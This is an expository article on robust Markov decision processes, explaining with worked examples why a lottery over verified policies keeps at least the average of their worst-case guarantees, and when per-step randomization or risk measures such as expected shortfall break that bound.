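# Worst-case guarantees for mixtures of verified policies when the world model is uncertain

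## Policies, world models and worst-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a decision rule will perform at least to a stated level under every candidate description of the world in a given set. Engineers look for such guarantees when they don't know exactly how the environment will respond to a system's actions, as with a drone flying in uncertain weather. Sometimes they have several decision rules, each with its own guarantee. Choosing at random which one to run is itself a decision rule, with its own worst case. The mathematical relation between that worst case and the separate proofs is fairly simple, but easy to get wrong in several ways. The tools for studying it come from operations research and from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines.

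### A decision problem small enough to do by hand

The standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the possible next states for every state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with three states: a start state, Good and Bad. At the start, the decision maker chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to Good with probability p and to Bad with probability 1 − p, and action 2 reverses these probabilities. From Good or Bad, the process returns to the start regardless of the action, and this repeats forever. Each visit to Good gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives a reward.

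A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, from what the decision maker has observed so far. "Always take action 1" is a policy. So is "take action 1 the first time, stay with it if it led to Good, and otherwise switch", which needs a memory. A policy's value is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In the example, always taking action 1 has the value

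p × γ / (1 − γ²).

With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9 that comes to about 3.79. Always taking action 2 is worth about 0.95.

Safety researchers often evaluate a policy by the probability that a run satisfies a specification, rather than by total reward. A specification is a precise statement of what counts as acceptable, such as "no collision during the trip" for a car. In the toy example, the specification could be "the first move leads to Good". Action 1 satisfies this with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, so at p = 0.8 the two policies have values of 0.8 and 0.2. Total reward and probability of satisfaction are both averages over the runs that a policy can produce, so most of what follows applies to either, and "value" can mean either one.

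All these figures depend on a world model, a full description of how the environment responds to actions. Here the states and rewards are fixed, so the world model amounts to one number, p. A realistic model may contain thousands of transition probabilities.

### Why one world model is not enough

Nobody hands the decision maker the value of p. In practice somebody estimates it from records, or asks people who ought to know.

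Suppose that action 1 led to Good in 80 of 100 recorded cases, and we choose the best policy for the estimate p = 0.8. Grand-Clément warns that a policy that does well at the estimate may do badly at values close to it, because its value can depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that small errors can also accumulate along a path through the model.

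In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) sought to give doctors and patients a menu of blood-pressure treatments at each decision. They required that no sequence of choices from the menus lose more than 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (about eleven days in full health) under any plausible forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol. They certified alternatives for 93.6% of some 32.0 million adults who had more than one admissible treatment. When their construction ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, it met the same limit for only 0.2%. They measure loss relative to the best policy in each model, which is not quite the worst-case value defined below, but relying on a single forecast is risky under either measure.

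Asking experts does not remove the problem, because experts disagree. In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) studied the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia. Their model has two states, a low and a high probability that the local population persists, and four actions: do nothing, improve the management of fire and grazing, control feral cats, or put up nesting boxes. Four experts each supplied a complete set of transition probabilities. Two thought fire and grazing management would help most. The third had more confidence in cat control and nesting boxes, and the fourth ranked nesting boxes first. With so few birds to observe, no quick experiment could settle who was right.

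The problem persists even with large samples and established methods. In *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention*, Navickas, Glaveckaitė and colleagues (2026) applied nine widely used heart-risk scores, each with its own treatment threshold, to the same 11,174 middle-aged Lithuanians with metabolic syndrome. The share eligible for statins was 67% under one score and 3% under another, and fewer than 2% were eligible under all nine. Part of that spread comes from different thresholds, outcomes and time horizons, so it overstates the disagreement about probabilities. Still, a policy based on one of these scores depends on a choice that someone else could reasonably have made differently.

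### Model sets and the worst case

The cautious response is to keep all the candidate world models. A model set, known in the technical literature as an uncertainty set, is the collection of world models over which a guarantee has to hold. Two kinds of model set are common.

The first is a finite list of complete world models. They share the same states and actions, but each has its own transition probabilities, and one model applies for the whole run. With the four finch experts, the list has four entries. Suilen and colleagues call such a list a multi-environment Markov decision process.

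The second kind puts an interval around each estimated probability, and is the usual choice when the estimates come from data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, gives a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.94 for 80 successes in 100 trials. For 8,000 successes in 10,000 trials, the interval shrinks to within about 0.014 of the estimate. One of Grand-Clément's exercises is to show that if the set contains the true model with a given probability, a policy chosen for its worst case over the set achieves at least that worst-case value in reality with at least the same probability. In a problem with many transitions, the set contains the true model only if all the intervals contain their true probabilities at once.

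The two kinds differ in size and in whether their probabilities can vary separately. Picking an expert from the list fixes every probability at once, whereas in an interval model the probabilities for one state and action can vary independently of those for another. This independence is called rectangularity, and it will matter a good deal for lotteries.

Given a policy and a model set, the policy's worst-case value is the lowest value it has in any model of the set. In symbols, if V(π, M) is the value of policy π in model M, then

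W(π) = min V(π, M), taken over all models M in the set.

(For an infinite set, the minimum may have to be replaced by an infimum, the greatest lower bound, but for closed intervals the minimum exists.) Researchers usually picture an opponent, called nature, who sees the policy and then picks the model that is worst for it. This is another way of saying "for every model in the set", and it lets them use the mathematics of games without assuming that the world is hostile.

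Suppose one adviser in the toy example puts p at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.3, and the specification is still that the first move leads to Good.

| Policy | Value if p = 0.8 | Value if p = 0.3 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always action 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The two policies have their worst cases in different models, action 1 under the second adviser's and action 2 under the first's. Much of the later analysis depends on this difference.

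### What a verifier delivers

A verifier is a procedure, normally a computer program, that proves a figure of this sort. For interval models, this takes fairly little computation. At each state, the program gives every possible next state its lowest permitted probability, then raises these probabilities, starting with the next states of lowest value, until they add up to one. It repeats this until the values settle. Prism and Storm, two widely used verification programs, support basic checks on interval models. Other model sets can be harder to verify. Grand-Clément proves that even for a fixed policy, finding the worst case over a general convex set can be NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

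A verifier may therefore prove a lower bound on the worst-case value, called a component bound, instead of computing the value exactly. If the true worst case of action 1 is 0.3, then 0.28 is a valid component bound, though not a tight one, and 0.31 is invalid. Each bound applies to one policy, one specification and one model set. It remains valid if the set shrinks, since a minimum over fewer models cannot be lower, but adding a model or changing the policy requires a new proof.

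Some AI safety researchers favor this style of guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability, relative to the world model, is no greater than the bound. A proof that failure has probability at most 0.01 is equivalent to a component bound of 0.99 on satisfaction.

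Their definition allows the guarantee to rest on a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them. With a distribution, the guarantee concerns how likely a drone is to fly safely on a random day, given how often each kind of weather occurs. With a set, it concerns how likely the drone is to fly safely in the worst weather on the list, regardless of how often that weather occurs. Using a set avoids the need to agree on weights but gives a more pessimistic result. In their formal appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues also let a single world model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. They suggest describing people this way, with a set of possible behaviours for each person and a verifier that checks the specification against all of them, because an accurate and readable model of a human being may be out of reach.

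How far this can go for the most capable AI systems is a separate question. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) listed guaranteed safety by design as a priority. They also judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. The arithmetic of combining guarantees does not depend on progress with frontier systems, since it applies equally to a finch model with two states.

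### Drawing lots between policies

A mixture assigns each policy a weight, which is the probability of drawing it. One policy is drawn before the start and runs to the end. Drawing again at every step would be a different procedure with different guarantees.

One reason to use a mixture is to reach a compromise. People often disagree about how an AI system should behave, and Song and colleagues call for ways of handling such disagreements that the parties can accept. Voting is a familiar precedent, and a lottery with agreed odds is another candidate. For example, two conservation groups might each have a verified plan for the finch. Both accept the same specification for the bird's survival, but they prefer different plans because of, say, cost or the effects on other species in the area. If neither group will give way and the plans cannot run side by side, a lottery could give each plan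 a 50% chance.

The other reason to mix policies is protection against a wrong model. In Grand-Clément's version of the toy example, p is either 0 or 1, but it is unknown which. A policy that always takes the same action earns the maximum return in one model and nothing in the other. Choosing one of these two policies by coin toss earns half the maximum on average in both models, which is about 2.37 out of 4.74 when γ = 0.9.

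A policy that learns can do better than a lottery. In the same example, choosing at random once, observing where the first move led and then sticking with whichever action must be right secures about 4.29 in either model. This works because a single observation identifies the true model, which rarely happens with an endangered bird. Grand-Clément also notes that randomized decisions are hard to defend to practitioners, in medicine for instance, because they leave part of the decision to a random number generator. A lottery's guarantee also holds only on average over the random choice, which may not reassure a patient.

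If the parties go ahead anyway, they will want to know what guarantee they have. In any single world model, the mixture's value is the weighted average of its policies' values. A set of models makes the guarantee harder to determine, because each policy's bound concerns the worst model for that policy, and different policies may have different worst models. In the example of the two advisers, a verifier has proved bounds of 0.3 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 2, and a fair coin will decide between them. What do the two proofs establish about the lottery?

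## Why a mixture's worst case is at least the average of its parts' worst cases

The two proofs show that a fair coin toss between action 1 and action 2 leads to Good with probability at least 0.25, the average of 0.3 and 0.2. This bound is valid but very loose. The two actions succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the coin toss succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever p is.

The averaged bound is the average of the component bounds, weighted by the lottery's odds. The mixing gain is the mixture's worst-case value minus the average of its components' worst-case values, using the same weights. In the example, the bounds are exact, so the averaged bound and the mixing gain are both 0.25.

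### The inequality and its proof

Suppose a lottery draws policy π_i with probability λ_i, where the weights λ_i are not negative and add up to one. For any model set,

min over M of Σ λ_i V(π_i, M) ≥ Σ λ_i × (min over M of V(π_i, M)).

The left side is the mixture's worst-case value, and the right side is the weighted average of the worst-case values W(π_i). The proof uses two facts.

Within any single world model M, the mixture's value is linear in the weights λ_i and equals Σ λ_i V(π_i, M). The probability of a particular run, meaning one sequence of states and actions, is the product of two factors. The policy factor is how likely the policy was to choose those actions, given what it had observed, and the model factor is how likely those transitions were under the world model. A lottery over policies replaces the policy factor with a weighted average across the policies and leaves the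 model factor unchanged. Value is the sum over runs of probability times reward, so the mixture's value is the same weighted average of the policies' values.

Grand-Clément proves the slightly stronger statement that a single ordinary policy can have the same value as the lottery in every model. After each history, this policy weights each component i by λ_i times the probability that component i would have chosen the actions taken so far, then averages the components' next choices using those weights. This construction doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the same policy works for every model.

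Matching a value in one model is much easier. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that, in a given model, a policy that randomizes at each state has the same probability of meeting the specification as some lottery over two deterministic policies, the best and the worst for that specification. But the odds needed for the match depend on the model, so the same lottery and policy may have different probabilities of meeting the specification in another model.

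The other fact is that the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima. In any model M, each policy achieves at least its own worst case, so V(π_i, M) ≥ W(π_i). Multiplying by λ_i and adding up gives

Σ λ_i V(π_i, M) ≥ Σ λ_i W(π_i).

This holds for every M in the set, including the one that is worst for the mixture, and that completes the proof.

The argument holds whether the model set is a finite list or a family of intervals. It also holds if a verifier supplies only lower bounds, provided they all concern the same specification and model set. For example, with a loose bound of 0.28 for action 1 and the exact value of 0.2 for action 2, the averaged bound is 0.24. The mixture's true worst case is 0.5, which is 0.26 higher. Of that difference, 0.25 is mixing gain and 0.01 comes from the loose bound.

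The inequality is much older than its use for policies. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, calls the lowest expected value of a bet over a set of probability distributions its lower expectation. The lower expectation of two bets added together is at least the sum of their lower expectations, and scaling a bet by a positive factor scales its lower expectation by the same factor. Together, these properties give the inequality above. Halpern also cites a converse due to Huber, which concerns any scoring of bets that has these two properties, changes by b when a fixed payment b is added, and never ranks a bet above one that pays at least as much in every case. Any such scoring is the lower expectation for some set of distributions. So the inequality holds whenever bets are evaluated by their worst case, and it comes close to defining that kind of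 evaluation.

### An example with two policies and two models

Policy A meets the specification with probability 0.9 in model 1 and 0.5 in model 2. Policy B meets it with probability 0.4 in model 1 and 0.8 in model 2. The mixture chooses between them with a fair coin flip.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Even mixture | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

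The averaged bound is 0.45 and the mixture's worst case is 0.65, so the mixing gain is 0.20. The mixture's guarantee is also better than either policy's alone, because each policy is strong in the model where the other is weak.

A positive gain doesn't always mean that the mixture has a better worst case than every policy in it. If the lottery draws A only one time in ten, the mixture's value is 0.45 in model 1 and 0.77 in model 2. Its worst case of 0.45 is above the averaged bound of 0.41, so the gain is 0.04. But A alone guarantees 0.5, which makes it the better choice for anyone who cares only about the worst case. Choosing the best weights is a separate problem.

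The averaged bound can be zero even when the mixture's guarantee is well above zero. Halpern describes a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on blue has a worst-case chance of winning of 0, because there may be no blue marbles, and the same is true of yellow. If a fair coin decides which of these two colors to bet on, the chance of winning is half the share of blue plus half the share of yellow, which is 0.35 for every possible bag. This is higher than the 0.30 from betting on red, the only single-color bet with a guarantee above zero.

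Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. Bet 5, which pays 2.35 either way, has the highest worst-case expected gain of the six. Bet 3 pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, with a worst case of 2.28, and bet 2 pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, with a worst case of 1.20. A lottery that draws bet 3 with probability 0.8 and bet 2 with probability 0.2 has an expected payment of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so its worst case is better than bet 5's even though each of its parts has a lower one. The weighted average of the two bets' worst cases is only 2.06, so that bound alone would not show that the lottery is better than bet 5.

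### When the gain is zero

Call the amount by which a policy's value in some model exceeds its own worst case its slack in that model. Subtracting the averaged worst cases from the mixture's value in model M leaves the weighted sum of the slacks in M. The mixing gain is therefore

min over M of Σ λ_i [V(π_i, M) − W(π_i)].

In model 1, policy A has a slack of 0.4 and policy B has none, while in model 2 these values are swapped. Mixing the two policies at even odds therefore gives an average slack of 0.20 in both models.

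Suppose each worst-case value is attained by some model in the set. Then, by this expression, the gain from mixing is zero if and only if a single model is worst for every component with positive weight.

If one model is worst for every component that the lottery might draw, all these slacks are zero in that model, so the minimum above is zero. Conversely, suppose the gain is zero, and let M* be a model that attains the minimum. The weighted slacks in M* add up to zero and none is negative, so each is zero. M* is therefore a worst model for every such component.

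Suppose a third policy, C, has B's two values swapped, with 0.8 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2. Its worst case is 0.4, the same as B's, but it falls in the same model as A's. An even mixture of A and C has the values 0.85 and 0.45, so its worst case is 0.45, which is no gain over the average of the two policies' worst cases. A verifier that reports only worst-case values would give B and C identical certificates. The figures 0.5 and 0.4 alone therefore can't justify a guarantee above 0.45 for an even mixture. A higher guarantee requires some information about how each policy does in the other's worst model.

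If the set contains a single model, that model is the worst case for every policy, so the gain is zero. This is consistent with a result that *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) restates for decision problems where the agent only partially observes the state. Deterministic policies do as well as randomized ones when there is one environment, but randomized policies can achieve a strictly higher worst-case value when there are several.

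A lottery between a policy with the same value in every model and any one other policy also has no mixing gain. Every model is a worst one for the constant policy, so the two policies share a worst model. Bet 5 in Troffaes's example is constant in this way. It raises the average of the worst cases if its fixed payment is high, but it provides no hedge.

A policy may have several worst models, and the condition requires only that the components share one of them. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the policy never reaches the only state whose transitions are uncertain, so every model in the set is a worst one. A verifier that returns one worst model per policy might well return different models for two policies that also share one. Getting different models is therefore a reason to check for a gain, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

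The assumption that minima are attained matters only for infinite model sets. Suppose p can take any value above 0.3 and up to 0.8. Action 1's value then has a greatest lower bound of 0.3, but no model produces it. A lottery over two policies with this property would have no gain and no worst model. Grand-Clément proves that the minimum exists whenever the model set is compact, which for transition probabilities means that the set includes its boundary.

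### The averaged bound as a game against a freer opponent

There is another way to see where the gain comes from. The weighted average of the separate worst cases is itself the result of a minimization, in which nature picks a model M_i for each policy the lottery might draw:

Σ λ_i W(π_i) = min over M_1, …, M_n of Σ λ_i V(π_i, M_i).

If nature could see the coin toss before choosing a model, it would choose model 2 when the coin selects A and model 1 when it selects B, which would hold the lottery in the example to 0.45. The averaged bound would then be the lottery's exact worst case. The mixture's true worst case is the same minimization with the added requirement that all the M_i be equal. Adding a requirement cannot lower a minimum, which proves the inequality a second time. In the example, requiring the same model for both outcomes raises the minimum by 0.20.

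The mixture's worst case stays the same if the model is also chosen at random, independently of the lottery that picks the policy. The mixture's expected value is then an average of its values in the candidate models, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Halpern states the more general result that adding averages of the distributions already in a set leaves every lower expectation unchanged. The guarantee therefore also holds if the world switches at random between the candidate models from one run to the next, with unknown odds, as long as the switching is independent of the lottery.

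### Failure probabilities

Safety claims usually come as upper limits on failure, and for these the inequality turns around. Let F(π, M) = 1 − V(π, M) be the probability that policy π violates the specification in model M. Then

max over M of Σ λ_i F(π_i, M) ≤ Σ λ_i × (max over M of F(π_i, M)).

Policies A and B have worst-case failure probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.55. Their even mixture fails with probability 0.35.

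It follows that if every component's worst-case failure probability is below some ε, so is the mixture's, because a weighted average of numbers below ε is also below ε. This holds for any weights, even if the verifier doesn't know them. A developer with several policies, each with the kind of sound bound on failure that Dalrymple and colleagues place near the top of their scale, can therefore choose one at random to run without a new proof. If the developer instead runs two policies side by side, each with a failure probability of at most ε, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 2ε, because either one can fail.

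The benefit of mixing is also limited. In the model that is worst for component i, the lottery still draws that component with probability λ_i, so the mixture's worst-case failure probability is at least λ_i times the component's. For example, if an even lottery mixes two policies that each fail with probability 0.01 in their worst models, the mixture's worst-case failure probability lies between 0.005 and 0.01. Mixing therefore reduces the risk by at most half a percentage point in this example, and large reductions are possible only when the policies have weak guarantees.

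Mixing gives no gain when the worst-case probability of success must be 1, because a weighted average of probabilities equals 1 only if every probability with positive weight is 1. Something similar holds for the harder problem of finding good policies. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) study the worst-case probability, over a finite list of models, of satisfying a parity objective, which is a general way to express requirements on infinite runs. They show that deterministic policies are enough to determine whether a worst-case probability of 1 is achievable, but that randomization can be necessary for probabilities below 1.

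### Criteria for which the argument fails

The proof applies to any criterion that is an average over runs. It also applies to a loss relative to a benchmark, as long as the benchmark is a fixed number within each model. Song and Marrero's limit on the loss relative to the best policy meets this condition, so if each treatment plan stays within the limit under every plausible forecast, a lottery among the plans does too.

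The benchmark can also be a policy already in use. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) gives an example with two possible sets of transition probabilities in which no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement over the existing one. Randomized policies can do better because they hedge between the two possibilities.

If a criterion counts only the worst runs, a mixture can score worse than each of its components, even with no uncertainty about the world model. Suppose the score is the average loss in the worst half of runs. One policy always loses 1, so it scores 1. Another loses 2 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise. Its worst half is split equally between runs that lose 2 and runs that lose nothing, so it also scores 1. An even mixture of the two loses 2 in 12.5% of runs, 1 in 50% and nothing in the rest. A quarter of its worst half loses 2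 and three quarters lose 1, so the mixture scores 1.25 and breaks a limit of 1 that both components meet.

This measure is called expected shortfall, and financial regulators use it to set capital requirements. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves that a mixture's expected shortfall is never less than the weighted average of its components', so within one model, mixing never improves on that average. The proof shows that this happens because the worst half of the mixture need not contain the worst half of each component. In the example, it contains 75% of the steady policy's runs and only the 25% of the risky policy's runs that lose 2. The mixture's expected shortfall equals the weighted average if the cut-off between the worst half and the rest falls at the same loss for all the components.

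Grand-Clément, who uses the name conditional value-at-risk, describes the same measure as a kind of worst case in which an opponent may raise the probability of any run to at most a fixed multiple of its original value, here double. Although this resembles nature picking a model, the proof of the inequality does not apply, because it needs the weights λ_i to be the same in every model. Here the coin toss that selects the policy is part of the run, so the opponent can change the weights. It shifts the odds from 50:50 to 75:25 in favor of the steady policy and makes the risky policy lose 2 every time, for an expected loss of 1.25.

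Dividing the stake, where possible, works better than drawing lots, though a policy for an endangered bird is harder to divide than a portfolio of shares. Someone who could take half of each loss would lose 1.5 with probability 0.25 and 0.5 otherwise, which again scores 1. Tselishchev notes that, in general, splitting never scores worse than the corresponding lottery.

With several world models, hedging between models lowers the mixture's score, while the effect on the tail raises it. Either effect may be larger, so the component scores alone don't determine the net change.

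Quantiles are even less predictable. Value-at-risk is a cut-off loss that a run exceeds with at most a given probability. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that it is neither convex nor concave under mixing, so a mixture's value-at-risk can be above or below the average of its parts' values. For example, if one policy loses 10 in 40% of runs and nothing otherwise, and another always loses 10, their median losses are 0 and 10, which average 5, but an even lottery between them has a median of 10. If instead one policy never loses anything and the other loses 10 in 60% of runs, the medians are again 0 and 10, but the lottery's median is 0.

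However, mixing preserves a quantile requirement if all the components share the same threshold. For example, "the loss exceeds 10 in at most 5% of runs" limits the probability of failure, where failure means a loss above 10. If every component satisfies this requirement in every model, so does any mixture of them.

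## Drawing a policy once versus randomizing at every step

The averaged bound applies when the controller draws one policy at the start and follows it throughout. In per-step randomization, the controller instead uses the same weights to draw a policy again before each action. The averaged bound can then fail, even if every component policy is perfectly safe.

### Two rooms and two worlds

A run consists of two moves, each left or right. The first move takes the agent from the start into room U or room V, and the second ends the run safely or unsafely. The agent can see which room it is in but doesn't know which of two worlds it is in.

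| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left from the start leads to | U | V |
| Right from the start leads to | V | U |
| Safe move in U | left | right |
| Safe move in V | right | left |

The policy "always left" enters U in world 1 and V in world 2, and left is safe in both cases. "Always right" enters V in world 1 and U in world 2, and right is safe in both cases. Each policy is therefore safe with probability 1 in both worlds, and so is any lottery between them, as the averaged bound implies.

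Suppose instead that the agent tosses a fair coin before each move. Whichever room it enters, exactly one move is safe, and the second toss selects that move with probability 1/2. The worst-case value is therefore 1/2, although both component policies have a worst-case value of 1. The value would still be 1/2 if the agent were known to be in world 1, so uncertainty about the world does not cause this loss.

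The loss comes from runs that neither policy would produce. Drawing one policy by lottery leads to left-left or right-right. Tossing separately at each step also leads to left-right and right-left, with probability 1/4 each, and each is unsafe in both worlds. The proofs for the two policies don't cover these runs, because neither policy switches direction.

In the proof of the inequality, the lottery's policy factor was a weighted average of the components' policy factors. Write h_t for the history up to step t, meaning everything the agent has observed and done by then. For two policies A and B with weights λ and 1 − λ, the policy factor of a run with actions a_0, a_1, … is

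- for a lottery: λ ∏ π_A(a_t | h_t) + (1 − λ) ∏ π_B(a_t | h_t)
- for per-step randomization: ∏ [λ π_A(a_t | h_t) + (1 − λ) π_B(a_t | h_t)]

An average of products generally differs from a product of averages. The two are equal if only one move matters, and they are also equal in some longer problems. In the earlier example with the states Good and Bad, the process returns to the start whatever the agent does, so tossing a coin at every visit earns the same on average as tossing it once.

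Uneven odds reduce the loss in the two-room example but do not eliminate it. If each draw selects "always left" with probability λ, the agent is safe with probability λ² + (1 − λ)², which is 0.82 for λ = 0.9. The loss grows with the number of safe moves required. If the agent had to make nine safe moves in the room instead of one, flipping a fair coin at every step would succeed with probability 1/512, while the lottery would still succeed every time.

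### Copying the lottery's state-action frequencies

A less crude way to replace the lottery is to work out how often it takes each action in each state, and then build a memoryless policy, one that looks only at the current state, with the same frequencies. The state-action frequency of action a in state s is the discounted number of times that the agent is expected to take a in s:

μ(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in s at step t and takes a).

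As Grand-Clément shows, a policy's value is the sum over all states and actions of μ(s, a) times the expected immediate reward. Two policies with the same frequencies in a model therefore have the same value in it. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability with which the memoryless policy should take a in s. (If the agent never visits s, any choice will do.)

In world 1, an even lottery between the two safe policies enters U only when it has drawn "always left" and V only when it has drawn "always right", so it always goes left in U and right in V. The memoryless copy therefore tosses a fair coin for the first move, then goes left in U and right in V. The copy is safe with probability 1 in world 1, but with probability 0 in world 2, where both of these second moves are wrong.

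| How the agent chooses | World 1 | World 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair lottery, held once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin at every step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Memoryless copy from world 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A memoryless policy that picks its first move with a fair coin is safe with probability at most 1/2 in the worse of the two worlds, however it picks its second move. Suppose it goes left with probability u in room U and v in room V. It is then safe with probability (u + 1 − v)/2 in world 1 and (v + 1 − u)/2 in world 2. These probabilities add up to 1, so the smaller is at most 1/2.

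The copy fails because the frequencies depend on the transition probabilities. The discounted time an agent spends in a state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow in from other states, and that flow depends on the world. In world 2, matching the lottery's frequencies requires going right in U and left in V, the reverse of world 1.

If the models differ only in their rewards and share all their transition probabilities, this problem disappears. Grand-Clément proves that memoryless policies can then achieve every combination of values, one for each model, that policies with memory can. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, study this kind of problem, with one set of transition probabilities and several costs. They restrict attention to policies that depend only on the current state and the time, citing an earlier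 theorem that this loses no Pareto-optimal outcome. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no policy can lower one cost without raising another.)

Randomization remains useful in that setting. In an example that Feinstein and colleagues borrow from earlier work, the first move determines which of two costs the agent incurs from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, each deterministic policy costs 9 on one measure and 0 on the other, while choosing the first move with a fair coin gives an expected cost of 4.5 on both. Two conservation groups that agree on how the finch will respond to each action, but care about different costs, could therefore use a memoryless policy instead of a lottery. Experts who disagree about how the finch will respond can't rely on this result.

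### A policy with memory that matches the lottery everywhere

The history-dependent policy mentioned earlier, from Grand-Clément's Theorem 4.2, does match the lottery in every model. After history h_t, it gives component i the weight

w_i(h_t) = λ_i ∏ π_i(a_k | h_k) / Σ_j λ_j ∏ π_j(a_k | h_k),

where the products run over the steps k before t. The policy then takes action a with probability Σ_i w_i(h_t) π_i(a | h_t). If no component could have produced the history, the choice doesn't matter, because the policy never reaches that history.

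The denominator, D_t, is the probability factor that the lottery assigns to the actions taken before step t, and D_0 = 1 because the weights add up to one. The new policy takes the action a_t with probability D_{t+1}/D_t. When we multiply these fractions along a run, everything cancels except the last numerator, which is the lottery's policy factor for the whole run. The model factor is the same for both procedures, so every run has the same probability under both, whatever the world model.

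By Bayes' rule, the weight w_i(h_t) is also the probability that a lottery had drawn component i, given what has happened so far. The visited states affect this probability only through their effect on what each policy would do. They provide no further evidence about which policy is running because the world's response to an action is the same whichever policy chose it, so the transition probabilities cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

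In the two-room example, the policy chooses its first move by flipping a fair coin. If it goes left, "always right" then has weight 0 and "always left" has weight 1, so it goes left again. It is therefore safe with probability 1 in both worlds.

The reweighting is more gradual when the components randomize. Suppose policy A goes left with probability 0.9 at each move and policy B with probability 0.2. In either world, the agent is safe whenever its two moves agree, which happens with probability 0.82 under A and 0.68 under B. Drawing A or B once with equal probability is therefore safe with probability 0.75.

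The reweighted policy first goes left with probability 0.55. After a left, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the probability of another left becomes about 0.77. After a right, A's weight falls to about 0.11, and the probability of another right is about 0.72. The moves agree with probability 0.55 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.72, or 0.75 without rounding, the same as for the lottery. If the policy kept its weights at 0.5 for the second move, it would be safe with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, which is lower than either component's guarantee.

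### Kuhn's theorem

The construction is a version of a theorem about games that Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. Game theorists call a lottery over complete deterministic plans a mixed strategy, and a rule that randomizes each action separately a behavioral strategy. Kuhn proved that if the player has perfect recall, every strategy of either kind has an equivalent of the other kind. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) explains that players with perfect recall never forget what they knew or did earlier. They don't have to see everything that happens in the game.

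When the components are deterministic, each product in the formula above is either 1 or 0, so the policy discards any component that would have acted differently by now and rescales the weights of the others. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) applies this to finite lists of models in which the agent only partly observes the state. Its method for finding the policy with the best worst case produces a lottery over deterministic policies, and the paper shows how to convert that lottery into a single policy that randomizes its actions and has the same value as the lottery in every model.

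To continue correctly, the agent must remember its own actions. Suppose that in the two-room example it records the rooms it has visited but not its moves. When it reaches U, it can't tell whether it went left in world 1 or right in world 2. Its second move can depend only on the room, so after a fair first toss its worst-case value is again at most 1/2.

Kuhn's theorem also works in the other direction, which helps explain why flipping a coin at every step broke the guarantee. The coin flips are equivalent to drawing one of four plans at the start, each with probability 1/4: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. Their worst-case values are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/2, the value the coin achieves. The inequality therefore holds for per-step randomization when these four plans are the components, but two of them are unverified. Verifying every plan is rarely practical, since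 switching between two policies over T steps can follow up to 2^T patterns. Verifying the blended policy directly is usually easier.

### How much memory the equivalent policy needs

Kuhn's theorem allows unlimited memory, which no real controller has. Main and Randour study how far it holds for policies with finitely many memory states. They prove that any lottery over finitely many deterministic policies of this kind is equivalent to some finite-memory policy that randomizes only its actions. The equivalent policy tracks the memory state each deterministic policy would now be in, or records that the past actions have ruled that policy out.

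Randomizing at every step can take far more memory than drawing a policy once. In one example, an agent repeatedly enters one of n numbered rooms at random, or a final room that it never leaves. Policy m takes a special action in room m and in the final room, and a common action in every other room. Whenever the agent takes the common action in room k, it rules out policy k, which would have taken its special action there. By the time the agent reaches the final room, the remaining policies can be any nonempty subset of the n policies, and the agent must remember which.

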